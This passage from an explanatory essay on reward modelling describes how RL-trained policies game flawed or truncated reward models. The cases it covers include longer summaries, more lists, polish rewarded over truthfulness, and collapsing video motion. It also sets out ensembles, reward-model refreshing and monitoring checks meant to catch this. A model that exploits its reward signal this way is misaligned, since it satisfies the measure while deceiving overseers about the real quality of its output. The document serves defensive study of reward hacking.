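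Truncation could change the gaps between scores without changing many rankings. Suppose a full reward model scores true answers 2 points above false ones and polished answers 1 point above plain ones. If a shortened version reduces the first gap to 0.2 and leaves the second at 1, it still ranks equally polished answers correctly, but training will mostly reward polish. Rescaling the scores would not help, because it would enlarge both gaps by the same factor. Developers should therefore compare the two models' average gaps on each kind of pair, as well as their accuracy, using responses from the policy they intend to train.

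### Reward models that share their mistakes

Averaging several small reward models might help, since a response that one scores too highly may not get inflated scores from the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far this works in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models per task from each T5 model, so some reward models shared a pretrained backbone and others did not.

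All the reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on ordinary validation pairs, but their scores differed on the responses that best-of-N selected. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one used for selection scored these responses much higher than reward models from other runs did, because they had inherited some of the same errors from that run. The gap did not disappear in larger models.

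Ensembles of five reward models helped more when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-64 selection of summaries, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble from a single pretraining run, and 85.3% with one reward model. Even the more varied ensembles failed when all members rewarded the same feature. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

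Putting several heads on one truncated backbone is therefore a weak safeguard. If the shared layers never compute whether two claims conflict, every head will miss such conflicts. Varying the layers helps somewhat. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separately trained LoRA matrices resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their linear heads.

Shared errors also make a larger reward model less useful as a check. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the trained policies with both a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data. They found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2. A deeper reward model from the same family as a truncated one may likewise give high scores to the same bad responses, especially if both were trained on the same pairs.

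### Refreshing the reward model

As the policy changes, it produces responses of kinds that weren't in the reward model's training data. One remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model at intervals. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate that covering a distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, adds βd ln k to the gold reward. In the invented example with β = 0.5, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to about 2.30. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that fresh feedback is available, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

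Su and colleagues updated the head of their video reward model several times before each update of the generator. On its own, this did not prevent reward hacking. The share of videos with substantial movement rose to between 84% and 90%, depending on the learning rate, then fell below 20%.

CORE adds several restraints. The head also learns to rank good real videos above poor ones, so it learns more than how to tell real videos from generated ones. The generator gets no further reward once its video scores as high as a matching real one, and two other terms keep it close to real videos. A similar limit would help in the effort example. If a trusted 5-and-5 answer sets the target at 2.24, an assistant that already reaches 2.24 gains nothing by giving up its checking.

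With these restraints, motion did not collapse in the reported runs, but it is less clear whether the videos improved overall. In the paper's main comparison, CORE averages 84.05 over six measures, compared with 81.38 for the original generator. But an appendix that lists every run includes two with the same method and step count that average only 81.0 and 81.4. The reported runs also end at step 600, so they don't show how long the method stays stable.

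In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal vectors into the reward model. Their method, R2M, keeps the reward model's backbone frozen and uses a small attention module to combine the backbone's output with the policy's top-layer vectors. After each policy update, R2M trains this module and the reward model's head on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

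The table shows win rates after reinforcement learning. The chat results are for Llama 3 8B and include a correction for length, while the summary results are for a Pythia model.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Head refreshed | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with a Llama policy. Refreshing only the head helped slightly in chat but made summaries worse. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to new information in the policy's vectors.

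The new training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, not human judgments. If that model scores polished false answers above plain true ones, the new labels will repeat the mistake. The policy's vectors might still help a truncated reward model, because they have passed through all of the policy's layers and could contain features that the shorter backbone can't compute. But R2M used a full-depth reward model, so this is untested. The head would also need reliable labels to learn which of those features to reward.

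### Using a shortened reward model more safely

A developer considering a shorter reward model should first test it by category. For honesty, long-range consistency and subtle harm, the test should include pairs in which the worse response is better written, because a model that gives these qualities very little weight can still do well on equally polished pairs. Wang and Huang suggest another check for any reward model: change one quality of a response at a time and measure how much the score changes. Scoring the same edits with the full and shortened models would show which qualities the shortened one gives less weight. For example, fixing a contradiction might add 1.5 points at 32 layers and 0.1 at 16.

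Developers can regularly score a random sample of responses with a deeper reward model during training. The two models' absolute scores aren't comparable, but their trends are. If the shallower model's reward keeps rising while the deeper model's score falls on one category, the policy has probably found a weakness that the deeper model doesn't share, and training should stop or return to an earlier checkpoint. If both scores rise, the policy may still be exploiting an error that both models share. The results of *Helping or Herding?* support adding a judge with different pretraining and data, some human review, and simple counts of features such as length and lists.

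For best-of-N, screening with a short model can save much of the computation. If 64 responses go through 8 layers and the best 8 then go through all 32, the total is 768 layer passes, compared with 2,048 for scoring all 64 at full depth. The loss in quality depends on how many responses the short model removes.

In the effort example, suppose the 64 answers cover every split of the 10 units evenly. The 8 most polished answers have at least about 8.75 units of polish, so a perfect reviewer choosing among them can reach a true quality of only about 4.08. If the short model removes only the less polished half, the reviewer can still find an answer close to the ideal 4.47. This takes 1,536 layer passes, three quarters of the full amount. Screening with the short model is therefore safer for removing clearly bad responses than for narrowing the set to a few. Adding some randomly chosen responses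 to the shortlist would also let the developer measure how often the short model discards answers that the full model would have picked.
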